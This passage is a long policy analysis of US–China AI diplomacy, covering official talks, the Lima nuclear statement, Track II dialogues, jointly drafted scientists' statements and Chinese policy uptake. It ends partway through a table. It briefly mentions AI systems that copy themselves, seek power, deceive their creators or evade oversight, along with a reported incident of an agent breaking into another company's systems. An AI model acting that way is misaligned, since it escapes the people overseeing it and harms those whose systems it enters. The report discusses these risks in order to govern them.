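The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. By 4 December neither government appeared to have announced that it took place. China's commerce ministry is usually quick to report on its talks with Washington. When a new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the ministry announced it the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI suggests that the round was delayed, although the two sides could have met privately. A short delay would not necessarily break the September agreement, because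 UDN gives the deadline as the fourth quarter of the year, although Xinhua had given it as November.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club near Miami. Neither government had announced an AI agenda for the meeting by early December. Unfinished items include the dialogue, the working rules for the incident channel and the content of the guardrails, and the presidents could take up any of these without a new proposal.

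Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He added that Washington insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Chinese officials have reason to give this reassurance little weight, since Colby could have said the same thing whatever the American aim.

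### Why did the nuclear statement succeed?

Geneva ended without an agreement and Lima produced one, although the same two governments were involved and the same export controls were in force. The comparison is a little unfair to Geneva, which Geopolitechs described as a meeting for "setting up the table". Still, explaining the difference could help people who write proposals see what to copy. The later agreements provide a few more cases.

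| | Geneva talks, 2024 | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Reported military agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same duty for both sides? | No specific duty on record | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Bessent's account |
| Any inspection? | None on record | No | None announced | None announced |
| Presidents involved? | Only in arranging it | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Bessent's account |
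| Likely cost to each side | High for the US if it had discussed relaxing chip controls | Low | Low | Depends on which version applies |
| Published agreement? | No | Yes | Yes, in separate statements | No |

An equal burden is one possible explanation. The nuclear statement requires the same of both countries and does not preserve either country's lead, so it avoids the objection that a Chinese scientist might make to a freeze on training runs. The incident channel shares this advantage. But the military agreement also sets the same rule for both sides, and neither government has published it. Equal treatment may be necessary for a written agreement, but it does not seem sufficient.

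The absence of inspections probably also helped, because neither president had to let foreigners examine his nuclear command system or trust the results of such an examination. This absence cannot explain why some agreements were written down and the military one was not, because nobody has announced inspections for the military one either. Reluctance to accept inspections may explain why the two governments have not yet agreed on anything that would need checking, such as limits on training runs.

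The effect of unofficial preparation is harder to assess. Project Syndicate argued that governments often need unofficial talks to prepare agreements, because experts can work out the details before officials have to commit themselves. Months before the Lima meeting, it also cited human control over nuclear launches as something the two countries could agree on despite their different goals, so experts were evidently already discussing the idea. But preparation did not guarantee success for other ideas, such as the red lines on dangerous AI systems that Chinese and Western scientists jointly called for in 2023. The two governments have not adopted any.

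Every published agreement came from a summit, which is consistent with the idea that the presidents' interest helps produce agreements. According to Project Syndicate, Chinese leaders put politics first and treat AI talks as a matter of relations with Washington. If so, Chinese officials may be unable to agree on much until their leader wants better relations. But governments like to save good news for summits, so the presidents' presence may only explain when the agreements became public. Presidential interest was not enough in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met with great ceremony but published no new rule on AI.

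The best explanation for these agreements is that they required little sacrifice from either government. Neither government probably wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, so neither gave up much by ruling it out. A dialogue and a channel mostly take up officials' time. A broad rule on military AI would require a larger concession. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military had sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and a human who has to approve each decision would slow it down. That broad rule is also the one that remains unpublished.

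There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this explanation. First, people tend to judge how much each side gave up only after an agreement is made, and almost anything two rivals have accepted will then seem like a small concession. Second, if the two governments did give up little, the agreement is poor evidence of good intentions.

There are too few cases to show why the two governments reach agreements. In Lima, both accepted the same duty, it required little of them, the presidents were involved and there were no inspections, so any of these factors could explain the result. A case with only some of these factors would be more informative. For example, if the two governments published a strict rule on military AI, we could no longer explain their agreements only by how little they require.

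### How much more is possible?

On a pessimistic view, the two governments have already agreed to nearly as much as their relationship allows. Project Syndicate's analysis supports much of this view. It predicted that neither country would change its institutions or its basic goals for AI governance, and ruled out a grand bargain anytime soon. The Trump administration's statements also support it. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that regards its lead as a defence will not readily accept an agreement that might reduce it. The only use of AI that the published agreements require either country to give up is handing nuclear decisions to a machine, and they do not require either country to slow the development of any model.

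Others see the agreements as the start of something larger. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the dialogue next consider what developers must do before they release an AI system. Bessent's speech had already mentioned testing before release, so the proposal is not far from what the Americans said they wanted. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw September's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the improvement in relations last. Officials could then keep working together even if the presidents lost interest.

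Optimists can point to cooperation on fentanyl as a precedent. In 2023 Biden asked Xi to act against the Chinese factories behind the opioid, and the two leaders reached a political agreement. Unofficial talks and law-enforcement cooperation followed, and Project Syndicate reported that these had begun to yield results by the summer of 2024. In September 2026 the White House welcomed new Chinese controls on two more chemicals used to make the drug, according to ABC News. So a vague promise between presidents can lead to practical work. But China does not depend on those chemicals for economic or military strength, as it may come to depend on AI, and its leaders could restrict them without worrying that the United States would pull ahead.

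Military contacts are a closer comparison. Officers from the two countries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and a separate group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in early November. These meetings have become routine even though the two militaries regard each other as possible enemies. At the September summit the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but they had not finished it by early December. The Korea Times reported that progress had been slow partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. If they also disagree about the AI guardrails, a proposal that Chinese officials find acceptable could still fail in Washington.

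## What have unofficial US–China talks achieved?

American and Chinese experts were discussing AI privately more than four years before their governments first did so, in Geneva. The best-documented talks are between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which began a dialogue on AI in national security in October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls this dialogue the most durable channel of its kind. The organisers suggest that it helped bring about the presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but this is hard to prove.

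### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

At a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, visitors from Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two countries' experts could hold talks on AI. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described this in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. She is also one of the scholars the Global Times quoted against Amodei's essay. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said he had feared an arms race in which neither country understood what the other was doing. He hoped that any rules the two leading powers worked out would spread to other countries, as he thought nuclear norms had.

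The teams had met 14 times by February 2026, in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich, according to CISS (2026). Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official, was leading the American team in early 2025. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese side and also lists "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Most of those named are scholars at universities and think tanks, and two are retired senior colonels who worked at the National Defense University.

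Meserole said the teams published nothing about the meetings for the first few years, which took some pressure off the conversations. They also made time for dinners and side conversations. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail, and Meserole thought these were among the most useful things they did. The memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers. This matters because a government that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to take less care itself.

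The two sides also took turns proposing imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Schneider said the choice of scenarios was informative because each side proposed the dangers that worried it most.

Participants can pass the results to officials through their contacts. CISS does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries, and former American officials can brief their successors. One participant, R. David Edelman, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can take up an idea or reject it. He added that serving officials rarely have time for such long discussions.

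### What the teams agreed on

In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed the main positions the US and Chinese teams shared. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and follow international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep force proportionate. They also agreed that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams were also compiling a glossary of each country's AI terms.

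These are broad principles, and the teams did not say how anyone would check that an army followed them. The participants may have gained more from what they learned about each other. Dong Ting of CISS said that when the teams discussed "meaningful human control", they were also trying to understand why the two countries saw it differently.

The talks have since focused more on catastrophic AI risk. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks). Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely divided on the question. A year later in Munich, the teams worked on defining and preventing "loss of control", on grading AI risks, and on misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors.

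### Did the dialogue lead to the nuclear statement?

The timing fits the organisers' claim. The teams published their position on nuclear weapons seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed a very similar one in Lima. At the Brookings discussion two months after Lima, Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further, crediting the glossary for the progress. Both men had an interest in the dialogue's success.

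But the White House already wanted such a statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said he would seek a global accord to keep a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In November 2023, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* that the White House was interested in discussing the subject with China. An American arms control official then publicly invited China to match the US commitment, as Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reported. Washington therefore had its own reasons for seeking the statement and its own way of asking China for it. The teams may still have influenced American policy, since they may have agreed on the principle long before they published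 it.

The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing. One expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, and if so, China needed little persuading. But in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that the statement was not an easy win, because China is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Sullivan helped negotiate the statement, so he had reason to stress how hard it was. If he is right, though, Chinese scholars who had discussed the idea for years may have helped to make it look less like an American trap.

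Chinese participants have been less eager to claim that the talks led to the Lima statement. The CISS interim report, dated 6 April 2024, a day after the Brookings article, does not mention nuclear weapons. Xiao did not mention the Lima statement when she described what the dialogue had done in its first five years. Writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao praises the statement and calls Track II talks a "supplementary channel", but does not say that they produced it. These omissions are only weak evidence against the claim, since a Chinese scholar might think it unwise to take credit for a decision by Xi.

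The dialogue probably made the principle more familiar to people who advise both governments. Nothing public shows that the presidents would have failed to agree without the dialogue. A Chinese government paper that drew on it in preparing for Lima would be much better evidence of its influence, as would an account from an official who worked on the statement.

The official meeting in Geneva is a reason for caution about how much unofficial talks can prepare governments. After five years and nine rounds of talks between the expert teams, the two governments had still not settled the fairly simple question of what their officials would discuss. Ryan Hass of Brookings, another participant in the talks, later called the official meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

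### The talks in Thailand

In the same month as the Geneva meeting, another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand to discuss how militaries should test AI weapons. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* drew on interviews with two of the Americans: Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an anonymous former senior official.

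The former official said the Chinese participants at first preferred to discuss general principles. The Americans used role-playing to argue for more detail. In one exercise, a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" killed the other country's pilot because its algorithm malfunctioned. The participants realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done extensive work on safety and transparency.

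So the group turned to standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Neither government would let the other lead an inquiry into its military. The group was looking for a way to assure a rival that investigators would find the cause of an accident and that the weapon would stay out of service until someone had fixed the problem. This is a form of the compliance test, and the Thailand talks covered it in more detail than the general principles that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published.

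The American participants met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. They also intended to discuss the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons. That December, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed a white paper on testing military AI, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The paper probably came out of the same talks, since the subject and timing match, but DefenseScoop's article does not name the organisers.

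An unnamed participant in Thailand also claimed that without Track II dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023, because officials on both sides first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. This claim is more modest and easier to believe than the claim that the dialogues led to an agreement, but it again comes from someone who took part.

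### Interest without trust

Edelman said that "mutual interest", not "mutual trust", kept the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue going. Neither government trusts the other on AI, but both fear an accidental war and the misuse of AI by terrorists or hackers. Xiao and Meserole have both said that the dialogue built trust, but they meant trust among the participants.

If Edelman is right, a danger that both governments fear is enough to start talks, and Chinese officials do not first have to believe that the United States wishes China well. But foundations paid for the meetings, and neither government had to act on the results, so the dialogue's survival shows only that both had enough interest to let it continue. An agreement to limit training runs would depend on the same interest but require far more of both governments.

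Xiao said in 2025 that declining trust and technological competition had limited the experts' progress on confidence-building measures, and that new sanctions had made meetings harder. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she called the main obstacles "less technical than political" and asked governments not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue. She also criticised Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the official talks, which left much of the agenda to the Americans.

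American participants have different complaints. Schneider said the United States had published policies on military AI, but the Americans were still waiting for similar documents from China. Hass said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing while others moved things forward quickly. A sponsor who cancelled a dialogue after one or two unproductive rounds could therefore be making a mistake, although sponsors can also easily use patience as an excuse to continue unproductive talks.

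### What unofficial talks lack

The participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. When an audience member asked the Brookings panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. Deniability lets participants discuss nuclear war, but it also means that an American can infer little about what the Chinese army will do from a Chinese colonel's agreement, especially if the colonel is retired.

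Many of the same people also keep returning to the talks. Brookings presents its "consistent teams" as a strength, and regular members do not have to start over each time. However, the two teams may come to understand each other much better than they understand their own countries' officials. Xiao said the Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, which helps, and that these experts also meet among themselves.

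Companies are largely missing from these talks. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy or the military, and that few were technical experts or company representatives. Sun has first-hand experience as a member of the CISS team. None of the 17 people named in the interim report is listed with a company affiliation. This gap is more serious now that the teams have moved from nuclear command, which governments run, to loss of control, where the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence.

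Other organisers have brought in companies. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund included industry experts in their eighth dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing. The participants discussed AI and semiconductors and developed recommendations, according to the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Officials can join too. Chinese government agencies took part in a Track 1.5 dialogue in August 2026 that had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). But people may speak less freely when a regulator or a competitor is in the room.

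Travel and money also limit these talks. Xiao wrote that American and Chinese researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they should be able to take part without worrying that doing so would make future travel harder. She recommended meeting online or in third countries. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has depended on two donors, the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute. This funding keeps it independent of both governments, but it could struggle if either donor lost interest.

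### Which topics are safe to discuss?

Some Americans worry that these talks give away secrets. The former official in Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. This didn't worry him because he wanted the Chinese government to hear what they said, and an intelligence report might reach it faster. That attitude is sensible for messages about safety, but not for the details of an unreleased model.

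Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify useful but low-risk topics for unofficial talks in *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They were concerned that participants might spread knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities, or reveal how capable their country's systems already were. Their rough rule was that a topic is low-risk if people can discuss it without non-public information about technical details or capabilities.

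| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from outside audits and risk assessments before release | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| Regulation | Comparing national rules | Government intentions for AI development |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI to third countries | When to publish research; possible joint institutions | Exactly how developers secure model weights |
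| Safety methods | Keeping AI systems safe when they interact; detecting abnormal behaviour | Better use of human feedback in training |
| Testing models | Whether a model can copy itself or evade oversight | Whether a model can help build a bioweapon |

The last two rows need some explanation. Training on human feedback makes a model easier to steer, which makes it safer but also more useful, including to a rival's military. Testing a model for a dangerous ability often means trying to bring that ability out through prompts or extra training, so an American who explained how to test for bioweapons knowledge might also be explaining how to get it. A model that escapes its operators is much less useful as a weapon, so Guest and Williams thought tests for escape were safer to share, though they admitted that even these could help someone build more capable AI agents.

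Their rule is a good starting point, but it means avoiding problems in unreleased models, from which experts would often learn the most. Discussing public incidents can partly make up for this. Xiao cites the case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open-source model helped to contain it. Experts from both countries can discuss what is publicly known about such a case without revealing much about their own laboratories.

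The rule may also reinforce the view that American safety proposals are meant to contain China. An American who withholds a safety method because it would make Chinese models more useful puts the American lead ahead of reducing risk. That may be justified, but a Chinese scientist who noticed would have reason to doubt that safety was the only aim. The organisers could reduce this suspicion by agreeing on the same limits for both sides before the meeting. Guest and Williams did not decide whether US export controls on China belonged on the agenda, because they were unsure whether discussing them would be productive.

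## Does writing a proposal with Chinese authors help?

Chinese experts often object when other countries write rules and then ask China to follow them. Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University, wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. One answer is to have Chinese experts help write the proposal. They have helped write several since 2023, and some of their ideas have reappeared in Chinese policy, though it is hard to show that the proposals were the reason.

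### Four degrees of involvement

The smallest part a Chinese expert can play in a proposal is to sign a text that others have finished. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts that leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, in May 2023. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks at the convergence of AI* invited any interested reader to ask to add their name. A signature shows that the signer found the words acceptable, but it is weak evidence of the sponsor's aim, because people who suspected a trap would not have signed.

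Experts who comment on a draft can ask the writers to remove clauses that look like containment. The International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science, works partly this way. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Three Chinese scientists helped oversee the 2025 edition, and a Concordia AI staff member was one of its writers. Outsiders cannot tell how much such advisers changed, so a sponsor who wants credit for listening should publish the main objections and the replies.

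If both sides draft a text together from the start, Chinese authors help choose the problem as well as the words. They have good reason to look for a hidden aim of holding China back, and they would have to miss or accept it for it to remain in the text. Joint drafting is the best evidence a text can contain about its own aim, but it is not evidence about the aims of the US government, which did not write it.

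Finally, Chinese institutions can write the proposal themselves, with Western money, comments or ideas. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, comes close to this. It sets "red lines" for risks that developers should never accept and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The West seems to have contributed mainly ideas, since companies at the 2024 Seoul summit had already promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

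Those Seoul promises are the best comparison of foreign and Chinese authorship. Singer and colleagues counted three Chinese companies that signed the international version, two of them months after the summit. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then wrote a Chinese version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese authorship may have made the idea more acceptable. But companies also have more reason to please a ministry at home than the organizers of a summit in Seoul, and the two sets of promises were not identical.

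### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced the longest series of joint statements. The founders were Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Participants have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

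The early statements dealt mostly with loss of control. In Oxford in 2023, the scientists asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as Wasil and Durgin recorded. In Beijing the following year, the scientists defined red lines against systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice statement, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, again asked developers to prove they would respect such lines, and suggested that countries could make market access depend on compliance.

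In London in April 2026 the group predicted that within a year terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors would gain some cyberattack abilities that had previously required a state's resources, and said that biological misuse was "not far behind". They wanted governments and developers to set, in a legal compact, a level of cyber capability above which a model must be tested and its release may be delayed. They also called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

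The London statement has none of the four features that provoked Amodei's Chinese critics. It does not aim to preserve a lead, restrict one side or name China as the danger, and Chinese scientists helped to draft it. Each leading country would build its own capacity to test models, so none would inspect another's laboratories, and the statement does not mention chips. Two Tsinghua institutes publicised it on their websites. Chinese readers might have accepted the same text from Western authors alone. But the Chinese authors probably helped to keep the provocative features out, since they could hardly have signed a call for chip controls.

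Passages that are inconvenient for the signatories' own side are better evidence of their sincerity. The London signatories thought delaying release was particularly important for frontier open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. Many of the leading developers of such models are Chinese. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had argued in 2025 that open models made problems easier to detect, and in July 2026 Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI, as Kendra Schaefer noted in DigiChina's *Forum*. The Chinese signatories were evidently not just repeating their government's position, so their signatures are a poor guide to what Beijing will accept.

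Joint drafting does not guarantee that both sides read the same text. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the London statement in its original English and in an official Chinese translation. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The English defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and can do so, while the Chinese defines them as people who act without a government's authorisation. A private firm that hacks on behalf of an intelligence service would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. These differences hardly matter in an appeal by scientists, but they would matter a great deal in an agreement between governments that reused the wording.

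Companies were more involved in the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research that came out of a meeting in April 2025. The first edition covered how to assess risks, build safer systems and control them after release. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, which added ways for society to withstand misuse and failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese organisations, and one of the three lead writers is from Concordia AI. Staff from Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and CAICT contributed alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

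All of them took part as individuals, and the report describes itself as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". None of their employers has to do anything as a result, which helps explain why so many rivals could contribute. Casper and Mindermann also argue that sharing much of this research benefits everyone with little or no loss of competitive advantage. If so, the text easily passes the burden test, much as the presidents' nuclear statement did.

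### A joint text on export controls

A dialogue on the digital economy has to address chips, which scientists can leave out of a statement on safety. The dialogue that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations helped convene in October 2025 shows what the two sides can write together about export controls. Its consensus agreement names 16 Chinese and eight American delegates, including the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and a senior vice president of an American technology trade group.

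The delegates recommended that both countries move from "broad restrictions" on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to assessments and permits for uses without national security implications. A joint technical body would clarify the criteria for export licences and set out how companies and technologies could come off the control lists. The two governments would handle rare earths and magnets separately but in a similar way.

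Careful drafting kept the support of both sides. The recommendation applies to "both countries", so the Americans did not have to concede that their controls are the problem. The agreement attributes a disputed historical claim, that China's rare earth controls were a response to American restrictions on chips, to the Chinese participants. The delegates also agreed that the American restrictions would probably continue, without saying whether they should.

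The hardest question is which uses have no national security implications, and the wording doesn't define them. The same chips that train a shopping assistant could later train a system for choosing military targets. An American official who wants to deny China computing power might therefore reject the whole approach, while a Chinese official might hope that nearly every use would count as civilian.

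The United States later moved one advanced chip, the H200, to case-by-case review, which resembles what the delegates recommended. But the published agreement already mentions a US charge on sales of H200-class chips to China, so the delegates knew policy was changing when they finished the text. In November 2026, a US rule on remote access to chips moved policy in the opposite direction.

The delegates also agreed on two ideas more relevant to catastrophic risk. They wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a dialogue on loss of control that would be "not subject to bilateral pressures". They also wanted both governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.

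### Have Chinese policymakers used the ideas?

The clearest sign that the International AI Safety Report has been used in China is a May 2026 essay on relations with the United States from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank. The essay cited the report for the claims that AI was advancing rapidly and that managing its risks had become a global issue. A think tank's essay is not government policy, and this one cited the report for claims about the danger, not for rules that China should follow.

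The evidence in official and semi-official documents consists mostly of resemblances. Two Chinese texts are especially relevant. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with a document calling for international cooperation. In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guide to AI risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses this framework.

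| Idea in a joint statement | Similar idea in a later Chinese text | Another possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| States should encourage AI safety institutes (Venice, 2024) | CnAISDA | Britain and the US announced institutes in 2023, and Chinese experts backed the idea in June 2024 |
| Rapid shutdown of systems that cross red lines (Oxford, 2023) | "Circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in Framework 2.0 | A Chinese ethics document of 2021 already said that AI should always be under human control |
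| A third of AI research spending for safety (Oxford, 2023) | CnAISDA's document encourages countries to invest more in safety | Governments could easily think of this themselves |

The case for influence is strongest for CnAISDA, because Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, signed statements from the dialogues and then helped to build it. After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues concluded that safety ideas had spread into China through people like Yao and Xue. But they also thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. As of mid-2025, CnAISDA did not seem to test models itself. The ideas had also weakened, as the fixed share of spending had become a general encouragement.

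Ideas may also have passed from China to the foreign scientists. Xue chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 ethics document, two years before the first dialogue, so he may have brought a Chinese principle to them. Framework 2.0 proposed keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets, seven months before the London signatories recommended filtering out dangerous biological knowledge.

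In a July 2026 speech, Xi gave his first known warning specifically about loss of control of AI. The dialogues' signatories had warned of that risk for years, but the specialists DigiChina consulted saw explanations other than their influence. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, was not sure that Xi meant the same risk as international safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Chinese leaders took the subject more seriously because Chinese models were approaching the frontier.

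Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical about scholars in general, noting that many of their debates seem to have little influence on policy. But Framework 2.0 acknowledges laboratories, universities and companies, and a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory explained the framework on the regulator's website, according to China Daily. Chinese specialists probably have more influence when a regulator asks them to help draft a standard than when they sign a statement with foreigners. This is a reason for Western sponsors to choose co-authors who also write standards in China.

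A Chinese rule that repeated an unusual detail from a joint text, such as the one-third share for safety, would be stronger evidence of influence than a general call for human control, which could have come from almost any source.

### Objections to co-authorship

One objection is that the Chinese co-authors already agree with their Western colleagues. The same few names do recur. Yao, for example, has signed statements from the dialogues and NTI's statement on biosecurity, sits on the Singapore steering committee and is an author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Singer and colleagues describe the group behind CnAISDA as a minority in a policy world that cares mostly about development. Working with such people helps a sponsor find out what a sympathetic Chinese expert can accept, but the sponsor also needs to know what a sceptic would say. CnAISDA includes an industrial development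 centre with little connection to AI, possibly as a counterweight to its safety experts. A co-author from a body like that would slow drafting, but their agreement would be more informative.

Chinese co-authors can also contribute only their names, if a sponsor settles the content before looking for signatures. Readers can judge this better if a text states when each author joined and who wrote the first draft. The London participants reportedly drafted and signed their long statement within three days, so they may well have started from a prepared text. That would be normal for a meeting, but Chinese readers might like to know who prepared it.

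Signing may carry risks in China, although there is little public evidence of this. The most eminent signatories do not seem to have suffered. Xi publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a 2024 letter, after Yao had signed the Oxford statement. Junior researchers have less protection than Yao, who has a Turing Award, and some members of the Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have preferred not to be named. Sponsors should therefore let Chinese contributors decide whether to be named, even though anonymous help does less to reassure outsiders.

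Joint texts can be precise, though they are said to be vague because both sides have to sign them. Futurism complained that the Venice statement was "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might come about, but the same series produced a demand for a third of research spending and a prediction about cyberattacks that will prove right or wrong by the spring of 2027. Scientists can be this precise because they will not have to carry out what they recommend. The vaguest wording tends to appear where the two governments are in conflict, as in the undefined "national security implications" of the agreement on chips.

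Western critics may treat co-authorship itself as a security problem, for the same reasons that some Americans worry about unofficial talks. Singer and colleagues mention proposed legislation to restrict joint AI research with China. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose chairman signed one of the dialogues' statements, is on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. A member of Congress may oppose even a harmless proposal because a restricted institution's name is on it. An American sponsor may therefore have to choose between the Chinese co-author with the most influence in Beijing and one who would meet less opposition in Washington.

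## Should both sides carry the same obligations?

Chinese and American co-authors who agree about a danger still have to decide who should do what about it. They could propose a symmetric obligation, stated in the same terms for every party, or a differentiated obligation, whose level, timing or funding depends on a party's position. Identical terms can burden one party much more than the other when their starting positions differ, even if the terms sound fair.

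### Four rules that treat both sides alike

Suppose side A has 10 units of compute and side B has 2, where a unit is a fixed amount of processing power that runs all year. These numbers are invented. Each rule in the table is worded identically for A and B.

| Rule | Whom it restricts at first | A's lead afterwards | Could B catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | Both | Still 5 to 1 (10 units against 2) | No |
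| Both cut by half | Both | Still 5 to 1 (5 units against 1) | No |
| Common ceiling of 6 units | Only A | 3 to 1 (6 units against 2), and less if B grows | Yes |
| Shared limit on a single training run | Mostly A, if the limit is low | Still 5 to 1 in total compute, but small or absent in the largest run | Yes, in the size of its largest run |

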